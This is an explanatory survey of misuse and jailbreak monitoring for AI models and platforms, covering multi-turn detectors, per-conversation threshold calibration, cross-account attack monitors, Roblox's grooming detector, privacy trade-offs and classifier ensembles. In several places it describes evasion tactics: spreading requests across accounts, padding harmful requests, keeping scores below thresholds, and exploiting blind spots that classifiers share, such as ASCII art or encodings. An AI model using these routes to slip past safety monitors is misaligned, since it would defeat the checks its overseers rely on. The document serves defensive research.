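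The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* receives each turn's position, so it could learn to count turns. Long harmless conversations in the test data make this shortcut less useful. The detector first summarises each turn separately as 768 numbers. A second, smaller model then compares the summaries and can look up individual words when needed. The detector achieved 92.1% recall and 95.9% precision. A system could store the summaries instead of recomputing them, but the state would then grow with each turn, up to the design's limit of 24 turns.

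### Harmless conversations that change topic

The weighted sum fell below chance on conversations of equal length because its drift signal measures how much the topic varies, and harmless conversations often vary more than attacks. A member might ask the forum's assistant about the butler's costume, then about a recipe from the film, then about train times to the cinema, which is already far from the first question. Someone patiently trying to extract the film's ending keeps asking about the film and drifts very little.

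Two of the synthetic attacks exploit this. In one, the person stays within an agreed role throughout, and the weighted sum's AUROC was 0.268. In the other, long harmless messages surround the harmful request, and the AUROC was 0.255.

Mishra and colleagues recommend that drift alone should never trigger an intervention. They also suggest measuring it from something more stable than the opening message, such as the learning objective for a tutoring assistant, or the retrieved documents for an assistant that answers from a company's files. A general forum may have no such reference point.

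Letting the score decay is safer than resetting it whenever the topic changes. A reset would protect people whose conversations wander, but it would also let anyone clear their score by changing the subject. A change of topic doesn't affect how quickly the score decays. The system can also require several low-risk messages in a row before it lifts a warning, which Mishra and colleagues suggest as a defence against people who keep their scores just below the threshold.

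### False positives from repeated checks

A running score gives the system a new chance to flag the conversation at every message. If each check has a false positive rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false positive rate per check, f, is 0.1% and errors are independent, a harmless conversation has about a 2% chance of being flagged at least once in twenty checks and a 9.5% chance in a hundred. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of them, precision would be 47% with a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation, but about 4% with a rate of 2%.

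Checks on a running score are correlated because most of the state carries over from one message to the next. A harmless conversation that scores high at one turn will probably score high at the next, so wrong flags are concentrated in fewer conversations. Over twenty checks, the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged is between 0.1% and 2%, and measuring it requires testing on whole conversations.

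The remedy is to choose the threshold on whole conversations as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever any step of a safe conversation crosses the threshold. Their simpler method takes n harmless conversations and counts the number k that a proposed threshold would flag at any point. It accepts the threshold if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

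where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate per conversation. With 1,000 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 conversations and the threshold may flag none.

This keeps the expected false positive rate within the limit, averaged over the sets of conversations the operator might have drawn to set the threshold. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Both versions assume that future conversations resemble those used to set the threshold, and neither guarantees that the classifier will catch anything. Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on red-team conversations, using an earlier Llama Guard model that reread the conversation at each turn. The false positive rate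 stayed within the limit, but recall stayed below 80%.

The second version of Mishra and colleagues' network was sensitive to the choice of threshold. When they trained it on all five kinds of attack, a threshold of 0.476 flagged all of the ordinary ShareGPT conversations and a threshold of 0.492 flagged none. The ordinary conversations all scored within that range of 0.016, so a small change in how people write could cause the network to flag all of them instead of none.

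### Time to detection

A correct flag may still come too late. If the forum's assistant reveals the ending at turn six, a flag at turn seven can only stop it from adding details. The SafeDream paper therefore reports the detection lead, which is the turn number of the assistant's first harmful answer minus the turn number of the detector's alarm.

On the main benchmark, the five guards that judged turns separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.59 turns after the harmful answer. SafeDream raised it an average of 1.11 turns before. When its CUSUM total is high but still below the alarm level, SafeDream simulates the next three turns both as an attack and as a harmless continuation, and raises the alarm early if their predicted scores differ enough. Removing the simulation cut the lead to 0.53 turns. Simulating only attacks raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 25.6%, presumably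 because almost any conversation could become harmful if the next three messages were attacks.

The lead is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every opening message has the best possible lead. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee early warnings either, because a detector may separate harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly once they are over but poorly at turn three, when there is little to distinguish them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence from AI agents that a monitor can rank whole sequences well and still give no usable first alert at a low false alarm rate.

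A single threshold can give earlier warnings than more elaborate statistics. Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with a method that learns how scores are distributed at each step. In their experiments on mathematical errors, the more elaborate method caught more errors overall, but the single threshold flagged errors earlier, about halfway through the answer on average. The single threshold was also faster on harmful conversations, although one version of the elaborate method caught more of the red-team attacks.

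## Following patterns across conversations and accounts

A running score resets when someone opens a new conversation or account. Suppose the suspects in a film are the cook, the gardener, the niece and the butler. A member uses three accounts to ask the forum's assistant about the first three suspects, one per account, and the assistant confirms that each has an alibi. No single conversation reveals the ending, but together they rule out everyone except the butler.

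To detect this, a system has to keep some record of each conversation and compare it with others. It can group the records by account or by similar content. Either way, it stores information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Grouping related requests

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for services that offer AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. It is meant to catch cyberattacks divided into ordinary-looking tasks under different accounts. In the first test, a monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks divided within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among accounts.

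Their own monitor scores each request, together with the conversation before it, from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness. It then converts the same text into an embedding, e, and compares it with the centre, c, of each existing group of related conversations:

similarity = e · c

The request joins the most similar group and shifts that group's centre. If no group is similar enough, the request starts a new one. Each group stores its centre and a buffer of suspicious conversation texts, with their scores and session labels. The monitor deletes duplicates and sorts the rest by score.

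Most requests do not get a cross-account check. The monitor runs one if the request scores high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if its group contains enough evidence from other accounts. The evidence is enough when the k highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold and each exceeds a minimum. For example, with k = 3, a minimum of 0.4 and a threshold of 1.5, three requests scoring 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 would trigger the check, although none is alarming alone.

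For the cross-account check, a language model reads the group's most suspicious texts and decides whether to allow the current request. It is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request only because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

### Detection, wrong refusals and cost

Brown and colleagues hid 50 divided attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats and repeated the test with five samples of that traffic. Both monitors used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

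| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

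With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and equal false positive rates, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks, or five or six out of 50. It also did better when there was less harmless traffic, so the gain is probably real, though 50 attacks are too few to measure it precisely. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A real service may have thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one, far more than they tested.

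At a 1.47% error rate, a service would wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, which would be hard to accept in ordinary use. The high rate may be partly due to the test policy, which was strict enough to forbid the exercises used in security competitions.

The monitor also reduced the measured detection delay from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Because the measure counts a missed attack at its full length, some of this improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones earlier.

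The cost of each request has three parts:

cost = single-conversation check + O(dM + M log M) + qC

Here d is the length of the embedding, M is the number of groups, and C is the amount of computation the cross-account check takes. The factor q is 1 if the monitor runs that check and 0 otherwise. The middle term covers comparing the request with every group's centre and sorting the results. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, a million stored conversations and 1,000 groups, comparing a request with every centre takes a million multiplications, instead of the billion needed to compare it with every conversation.

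For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the single-conversation monitor. The team does not report the monetary cost. The single-conversation check calls a language model, so it probably accounts for most of the expense of an ordinary request.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months. They found that related requests worded differently could end up in neighbouring groups, so the monitor now checks several groups for each request. The stored evidence also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to get past a safeguard reuse variants of the same attempt across accounts.

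### Summarising what an account does

Some harm is easier to find by following one account. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tells the two apart. A language model summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cites representative interactions.

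A human reviewer reads the report and, if it looks serious, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Reviewers judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide on harm. The team gives no recall or false positive rate for whole accounts.

Anthropic uses another system, Clio, to look for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that the system exposed coordinated misuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation, and that Anthropic banned a network of automated accounts as a result.

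OpenAI also recommends looking beyond the single conversation. *Our commitment to community safety* explains that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users. Neither statement includes a detection rate.

### Detecting child grooming

On platforms where people write to each other, the clearest case for long-term tracking is child grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to exploit the child sexually. The early messages may be small talk, and the evidence may take weeks to build up.

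Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has used a system called Sentinel since late 2024. According to *Open Sourcing Roblox Sentinel* (Roblox, 2025), the platform's users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Sentinel captures these messages in one-minute snapshots but assesses each user's messages together over time.

Sentinel converts each message into an embedding and compares it with two collections. One contains chat from users with a long, clean record, so it includes the slang and habits of ordinary players. The other contains 13,000 examples from conversations in which human moderators found clear violations of the child-endangerment policy. Messages closer to the harmful collection receive a higher risk score, and Sentinel discards those that clearly resemble neither. "Where are you from?" counts slightly against a user because groomers often ask it, but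 asking it once isn't enough for a flag.

Because an average can hide the worst messages, Sentinel measures skewness, which shows whether a few unusually high scores stand out from the rest:

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

In this example, a user sends 100 messages that each score either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Messages scoring 0.9 | Average | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
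| 5 | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Skewness separates a user with five worrying messages from one whose messages all score 0.14. It also stays the same if the user sends ten times as many messages in the same proportions, so talkative children don't look riskier. But it is highest for a single odd message and zero when half the messages are worrying, so a system also needs other rules. Roblox says it looks for a continued pattern and also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples.

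Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the flags, and their decisions add new examples to the collections. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped the company send the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation, or roughly one for every 900 million messages.

Roblox's documentation describes the software as a way to find candidates for investigation that accepts some false positives to avoid missing real cases. The company doesn't publish how many false positives it gets. If Sentinel wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the 111 million people who use Roblox each day, analysts would have to clear 11,100 innocent users, about nine for each report. All these figures come from the company, which released the software while facing lawsuits over child safety, as The Star reported in *Roblox rolls out open-source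 AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025).

### What the research on early detection measures

Academic work gives error rates, but on less realistic data. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) defined the task as raising a warning while a chat is still going on. Its method classifies overlapping windows of 50 messages and never labels an unfinished chat safe. In the setting that later researchers tested, it raises a warning when five of the last ten windows look like grooming.

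In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on labels for individual messages instead of whole chats. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, to teach it when to flag a chat. They tested it on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

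| Method | Grooming chats flagged | Harmless chats flagged | Precision | Alarms raised at a risky message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 50 messages | 69 | 252 | 21.5% | 15 |
| Message labels | 69 | 40 | 63.3% | 22 |
| Message labels and reinforcement learning | 68 | 56 | 54.8% | 59 |

An and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement in precision, from 4.7% to 47.5%, because they count an alarm in a grooming chat as wrong if it comes at a harmless message. That is a fair test of whether the classifier has found evidence, but flagging a real groomer too early is a much smaller mistake than flagging an innocent person. Reinforcement learning improved the timing of alarms but slightly increased the number of innocent people flagged.

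The grooming chats are also much longer, averaging 2,050 messages against 36 for the harmless ones, which are short segments of longer exchanges. The final method wrongly flags about 0.5% of these segments. A friendship of 2,050 messages would contain about 57 such segments, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag would be about 24%. The errors are probably not independent, but the test can't show how often the method would wrongly flag two teenagers who chat every day for months.

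The data differ from real conversations in other ways. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) explains that the grooming examples come from chats with adult volunteers who posed as children to catch offenders. These volunteers often tried to get the other person to be explicit and arrange a meeting, which real children don't do. The harmless examples come from chatroom conversations between strangers, not between friends or relatives.

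### The privacy objection

Detecting any of these patterns means monitoring the private messages of people who aren't suspected of anything. Chehbouni and colleagues recount that when the European Commission proposed in 2022 to require chat apps to scan for child abuse, privacy experts warned of mass surveillance and said that weakening encryption would expose users to fraud and other attacks.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Roblox's chats don't have this protection, according to TechSpot, so Roblox can run Sentinel on its servers. Meta introduced end-to-end encryption for personal messages on Messenger in December 2023, over the objections of child-safety groups. A platform that uses it would have to run detection on people's phones, and Vogt and colleagues tested smaller models for that purpose.

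Chehbouni and colleagues propose training such a detector by federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its own messages and sends back only the changes to the model. At a 1% false positive rate, the federated model had a recall of 78%, compared with 83% for one trained centrally. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose the thresholds on the test data. The model changes can still reveal something about the messages, so the team added random noise to hide each user's contribution. The noise had almost no effect on accuracy, but users must trust the server that adds it.

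Federated learning protects the messages used in training, but someone must still receive the detector's alerts. A groomed child often trusts the adult and may dismiss an alert. Alerting a parent or social worker makes action more likely but reduces the child's privacy. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that police should never use the system directly, because it could wrongly accuse sex workers, LGBTQ people or people who date online. A detector on a child's phone also has access only to that child's conversations, whereas a platform can detect that one adult is sending the same messages to many children.

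### Keeping less, and for less time

AI developers have tried to answer the objection by limiting what their staff can see. Anthropic instructs Clio to remove personal details before grouping conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024). This reduces exposure, but users are not anonymous to Anthropic, which could still identify the accounts it banned. The summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe have the same access restrictions as the conversations.

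Short retention limits the damage from a leak or a later change of policy. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes a 30-day retention policy at Anthropic. But under such a policy, a system that relies on stored text cannot connect two steps taken five weeks apart.

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that customers either store the content themselves or hold the encryption keys, and OpenAI receives only a signal naming the type of activity. The company previewed the system in August 2026 and planned a technical white paper for September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The design protects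 the customer's content but makes a wrong signal harder for OpenAI to recognise, because its staff can't check the text behind it.

A platform can also store scores instead of text, deleting each message after scoring it. To update a user's skewness, it needs only four numbers: the count of messages and the sums of their scores, squared scores and cubed scores. But without the text, analysts couldn't check the scores and accused users couldn't dispute them. One compromise is to keep the text briefly and save it for longer only if its score is high enough to need review. Storing embeddings instead of text is a weaker compromise because they preserve much of a message's meaning.

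### Linking the wrong people and remembering too long

People sometimes share an account. If two brothers use the same Roblox account, five worrying messages from the older one go on the younger one's record, and measuring skewness makes those five stand out.

Grouping by content can also link people who have never met. If thirty students start the same security exercise on the same evening, Brown and colleagues' monitor could treat the similar requests from their thirty accounts as corroboration. The monitor might then refuse a student's request partly because of what strangers wrote. Similarity justifies a closer look, but a service should have separate evidence of coordination before it acts against an account.

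The red-teamers also found that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory too long and caused many false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious texts to the cross-account check. This reduces clutter, but ranking by suspicion can keep an old, misleading example at the top, and the published algorithm sets no expiry date for stored evidence.

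Decaying the score over time would help across conversations as it does within one, but over weeks instead of messages. With a half-life of 30 days, a score of 0.8 counts as 0.2 after 60 days and 0.05 after 120. A shorter half-life lowers innocent people's scores sooner, but it also discards evidence from the early stages of slow grooming. For the safety summaries that ChatGPT carries between sensitive conversations, OpenAI asked mental health experts how long earlier context should count. A service should also delete or reduce a person's score when a reviewer clears them, so that the same messages don't trigger another investigation.

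## Combining classifiers that make different mistakes

Running scores and account records both rely on a classifier, so a disguise that fools the classifier will fool it in every conversation and on every account. An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same text so that one can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on the rule that combines their verdicts and on whether the classifiers miss the same texts.

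### Combination rules

Suppose the film forum runs three classifiers. Each misses 20% of evasive spoilers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. The forum can act on a message if any classifier flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

If the classifiers' errors are independent, all three miss the same spoiler with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the "any" rule has a recall of 99.2%. Its false positive rate is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%, because one classifier's wrong flag is enough to flag a message. The "all" rule has a recall of only 0.8³, or 51.2%, but it wrongly flags just one harmless message in a billion. A majority vote has a recall of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, and wrongly flags about three harmless messages in a million.

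A weighted average uses the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no verdicts. For two classifiers,

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

where α is the weight of the first. The z values are often log-odds, also called logits, which stretch out the scores near 0 and 1. If one classifier gives a message 0.999 and another gives it 0.30, the plain average is 0.65, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 0.95. A very confident member can therefore outweigh a mildly doubtful one. This also works in the evader's favour: scores of 0.9 and 0.001 combine to 0.09.

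The operator has to choose a new threshold for the average. If two classifiers each give a message a score of 0.75, neither score reaches the forum's threshold of 0.8, but an ensemble threshold of 0.7 would catch the message. The lower threshold can be safe if harmless messages rarely get fairly high scores from different classifiers at once.

A fair test compares the recall of the ensemble and each member at the same false positive rate. Higher recall under the "any" rule doesn't prove that the ensemble is better, because one classifier with a lower threshold would also catch more spoilers and flag more harmless messages.

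### Shared blind spots

Now suppose 10% of evasive spoilers defeat all three classifiers for the same reason, such as a spelling trick missing from everyone's training data. Each classifier still misses 20% overall, so it misses one in nine of the remaining spoilers. The "any" rule now misses

10% + 90% × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

instead of 0.8%. Adding a hundred more classifiers with the same blind spot would never bring the figure below 10%.

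Classifiers can also wrongly flag the same messages, for example when members quote lines from a thriller. The table assumes that half of each classifier's wrong flags overlap.

| Rule | Recall, independent errors | Recall, shared blind spot | Wrong flags per million, independent | Wrong flags per million, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 80% | 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any | 99.2% | 89.9% | 2,997 | 1,999 |
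| Majority | 89.6% | 86.9% | 3 | 501 |
| All | 51.2% | 63.2% | 0.001 | 500 |

Majority voting loses most of its apparent advantage on harmless messages because it can't correct a mistake that every classifier makes. The "all" rule gains recall because classifiers that make the same mistakes also agree more often when they are right.

Classifiers in an ensemble therefore need to fail on different texts, and a classifier's own recall is a poor guide to how much it will improve the ensemble. Suppose classifier A misses 20 of 100 spoilers. Classifier B also misses 20, including 12 that A missed, so under the "any" rule A and B together miss 12. Classifier C misses 40, but A missed only 5 of those, so A and C together miss 5. C is the better addition to A if its wrong flags are acceptable.

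### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's exchange classifiers, alone and in pairs. They fixed the false positive rate by setting thresholds so that each classifier and each pair refused 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. The first classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the assistant being protected. The second was a small classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the third was an extra-small classifier about a third of that size. The attacks were about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been in the training data.

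The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than the small classifier and fewer than the extra-small one. Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain, although that pair takes more computation. The team plots these gains but doesn't give the numbers, so their exact size is unclear.

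To explain the difference, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks by how suspicious they were. The rankings of the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which the team interprets as more independent errors. That is plausible, but a correlation over all scores doesn't measure how many misses two classifiers share. They could rank the attacks they catch differently and still miss the same few.

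The team also chose the weight for each pair using the same attacks it tested on, which favours the ensembles. The bias is probably small for the pair of the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well. The production system uses weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, a difference that calibrating on WildChat hides. An operator whose users are mostly chemists would need to calibrate on their requests, since the average over general conversations could badly understate how often those users are wrongly refused.

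The red-teaming evidence for the ensemble is much weaker than the benchmark evidence. Red-teamers found one serious failure in 198,000 queries to the production system, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous system, which had two text classifiers and no probe. If both systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The benchmark evidence is also limited, because the 7,000 attacks came from people who were presumably not trying to defeat the probe and the classifier together.

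### Several classifiers and several versions of the text

An ensemble can also vary the text it classifies. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, rely on the fact that a disguised message must keep its meaning to serve its purpose. Their system uses a language model, Llama, to rewrite each message several times with the same meaning. Most of the rewrites should lack the quirk that fooled the classifiers. Each of the M classifiers scores the original and its N rewrites, which gives M × (N + 1) scores.

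On the film forum, with two classifiers and two rewrites, the scores might be:

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Teh bulter didd it | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| The butler was the murderer | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| It was the butler who did it | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The original message averages 0.23, while all six scores average 0.69.

Chai and colleagues weight the scores instead of averaging them equally. They first assume that a text should get less weight if the classifiers disagree about it, and that a classifier should get less weight if its scores vary between versions of a text with the same meaning. A small neural network then adjusts the weights using labelled examples. The team trains the classifiers and this network in turn, on separate data that includes evasive texts.

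The starting assumption about disagreement fails when a disguise fools every classifier equally, because their scores then agree and the system treats them as reliable. In that case, only the rewrites can correct the result.

The ensemble consists of BERT and four related language models: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. The team tested it on collections of hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, and its main results are for rumours on Twitter. Four attack programs altered characters, replaced words, rephrased sentences or mixed these methods. The table shows the share of altered tweets that each detector, including the strongest competing ensemble, misclassified under the least and most successful attack programs.

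| Detector | Least successful program | Most successful program |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT, after a language model cleans up the text | 19.4% | 34.5% |
| BERT, averaged over rewrites | 16.0% | 31.9% |
| Earlier ensemble that picks the most certain member | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| Five classifiers, averaged over rewrites | 12.1% | 19.7% |

The rewrites cut the most successful program's success rate by 43 percentage points, and the other four classifiers cut it by another 12. Varying the text helped much more than varying the model, at least among models as similar as these.

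In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues gave all 13 competing methods the same five classifiers and added any missing steps for varying the text and combining the scores, which makes the comparison unusually fair. On an attack program not used in training, the full system misclassified 13.2% of the altered tweets. They compare this with 15.4% for what they call the best competitor, but their results include 14.2% for the method that cleans up the text first, so the improvement is about one percentage point.

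Removing parts of the system shows where the gain comes from.

| Version, all with rewrites | Misclassified, unfamiliar program |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 23.1% |
| Five classifiers, using the most confident | 16.5% |
| Five classifiers, fixed weights | 14.8% |
| Five classifiers, learned weights | 13.2% |

Moving from one classifier to five with fixed weights removed about eight points, and the learned weights removed less than two more. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that equal weights are nearly as good as tuned ones. A team with limited time should probably spend it finding another classifier that makes different mistakes.

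The results are weak evidence of how often the system would wrongly flag posts in ordinary use. The published averages imply that the full system labelled about 16% of the non-rumours in the last test as rumours. The attack program had apparently altered those tweets too, so the rate on ordinary tweets should be lower. But 16% is more than a hundred times the false-positive rate Anthropic sets for its classifiers, and rumours made up 37% of the collection, far more than the share of harmful posts on most platforms.

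### Complementary guards and voting models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that guards on the market fail in very different ways. They used a benchmark called BELLS, which contains 990 prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised variants. They tested five specialised products and six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The general models received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

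The *BELLS Leaderboard*, from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, breaks down its benchmark results by type of disguise. NVIDIA's NeMo, running on GPT-3.5 with a detailed instruction, caught 98.3% of harmful prompts whose characters had been altered but only 25.6% of those that an attack program had refined step by step. ProtectAI's LLM Guard caught all of the refined prompts, of which there were only about 60, but none of the prompts encoded in Base64.

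Under the "any" rule, LLM Guard and NeMo would together catch at least 98.3% of the prompts with changed characters and all of the refined ones, however much their errors overlap. But the pair would also wrongly flag every harmless prompt that either one flags. LLM Guard flagged 80% of harmless requests that came in an elaborate jailbreak template and caught only 0.2% of harmful questions asked directly, so it evidently reacts to the template rather than the request. NeMo wrongly flagged 18.9% of ordinary harmless prompts. An operator therefore needs to check how potential members of an ensemble behave on harmless texts as well as on evasive ones.

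The general models did better overall. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether or not they were disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, describes a preliminary test of voting among three such models: GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5. The vote caught 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model. Only GPT-4o had a lower false positive rate than the vote.

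The test used only 100 prompts, including both harmful and harmless ones. If half were harmful, four percentage points amount to two prompts. The post also doesn't state whether one vote was enough or two were needed. The result justifies little more than running a larger test.

Specialised guards have since caught up in ordinary moderation. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems on a new set of prompts. Qwen3Guard, a specialised model, caught 94.9% of plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 93.5% for the best general model. But specialised guards still tended to mistake jailbreak wording for harmful content. They wrongly flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests worded as jailbreaks, compared with 14.2% for general models.

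### Where useful differences come from

The best-supported way to make classifiers err differently is to give them different inputs. Anthropic's probe and text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe takes the assistant's activations as input instead of the text. This may be especially useful against encoded text. An assistant has to decode a request before it can answer usefully, so the decoded content should appear somewhere in its activations even if a smaller guard model can't decode the text. Rewriting or decoding the message also changes the input. A system that classifies both the original and the decoded text and acts on the higher score is already using the "any" rule.

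Varying only the architecture is a less reliable way to get classifiers that make different mistakes. Chai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Jin and colleagues, who altered texts until a convolutional network misclassified all of them. An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, then misclassified 84.9% of the same texts, and BERT misclassified 90.2%. The three models had much the same weaknesses despite their very different designs. Combining Anthropic's two text classifiers, which differ mainly in size, also brought little improvement.

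Different training data should help, since classifiers learn shortcuts from their examples, but none of these experiments varies only the data. NeMo and LLM Guard also differ in design and purpose. Test results can also be distorted when a classifier and the model that wrote the test prompts come from the same developer. A model from the company Mistral caught 97% of harmful prompts in an early run of BELLS-O, where another Mistral model had written some of them. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score moved much. An operator who fitted ensemble weights to the original prompts would have given the Mistral model too much influence.

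Policy wording matters because classifiers given the same instruction can share its gaps. In the BELLS category for harmful expert advice, all six general models received the same instruction and caught between 3% and 30% of the prompts. Llama Guard 4, which follows its own policy, caught 46.7%, although it did worse than GPT-4 in most other categories. The comparison is only suggestive because each category had just 30 harmful prompts and Llama Guard also differs in its training.

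Classifiers can also disagree without either making an error if their policies differ. If one flags text that names the murderer and another flags any mention of the last ten minutes, an ensemble that flags whatever either one flags will always enforce the stricter rule. The classifiers should all apply the same policy, worded differently for each.

The same model can judge a prompt differently when it classifies it than when it answers it. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers conflicted with its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures include refusals of prompts the model had classified as harmless, but the main concern is prompts it classifies as harmful and answers anyway. For models that do this, a separate classification step with the same model could stop requests that the assistant fails to refuse.

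### People who look for the shared weakness

An evader needs only one text that defeats the whole ensemble, so they will search where its classifiers make the same mistakes.

If one classifier misses 20% of evasive texts, a person trying random wordings needs five attempts on average to get past it. With three classifiers and the "any" rule, the average rises to 125 if their mistakes are independent, but only to about ten if they share the blind spot described earlier. Once the person understands why a wording worked, they can use the same trick every time.

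The rule for combining classifiers determines how many of them attackers have to fool. Attackers must fool every classifier if the ensemble flags text when any one of them does, but only one if all of them must agree. If the ensemble averages logits, text that one classifier scores as harmful can still pass if another gives it a low enough score. Combining the rules can limit this, for example by flagging text when either the average exceeds its threshold or any single score exceeds a very high one.

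Chai and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for their ensemble. In simplified form, if each of K scores has variance σ² and their expected average lies a distance δ on the correct side of the threshold, then

P(correct verdict) ≥ 1 − σ²/(Kδ²)

The guarantee improves as K grows because independent errors cancel out in an average. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, a single score guarantees a correct verdict at least 56% of the time. Thirty scores, from five classifiers and six versions of the text, raise this to 98.5%.

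But the formula has no term for correlation between the scores. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, σ²/K becomes

σ²(1/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ)

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, thirty scores guarantee only 77.0%, and an unlimited number would guarantee 77.8%. These are minimums, and the true rates could be higher. They still show why copies of the same classifier soon stop adding protection.

The guarantee also assumes that a message and its rewrites have the same expected score. But an evader chooses a message because its score is low, and an evader who knows about the rewrites can look for a wording whose rewrites also score low. In the second experiment, every detector was tested on the same altered tweets, so nobody had tailored them to the complete system.

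Majority voting can make a shared weakness worse. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests written in ASCII art, where keyboard characters form pictures of letters, and the median recall was 11.6%. Three independent classifiers with that recall would catch only 3.7% by majority vote, because at least two would have to catch the same request. The two systems that caught most of these requests also flagged most harmless ASCII art, so adding one of them would mainly block ASCII art regardless of content.

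### The price of running every member

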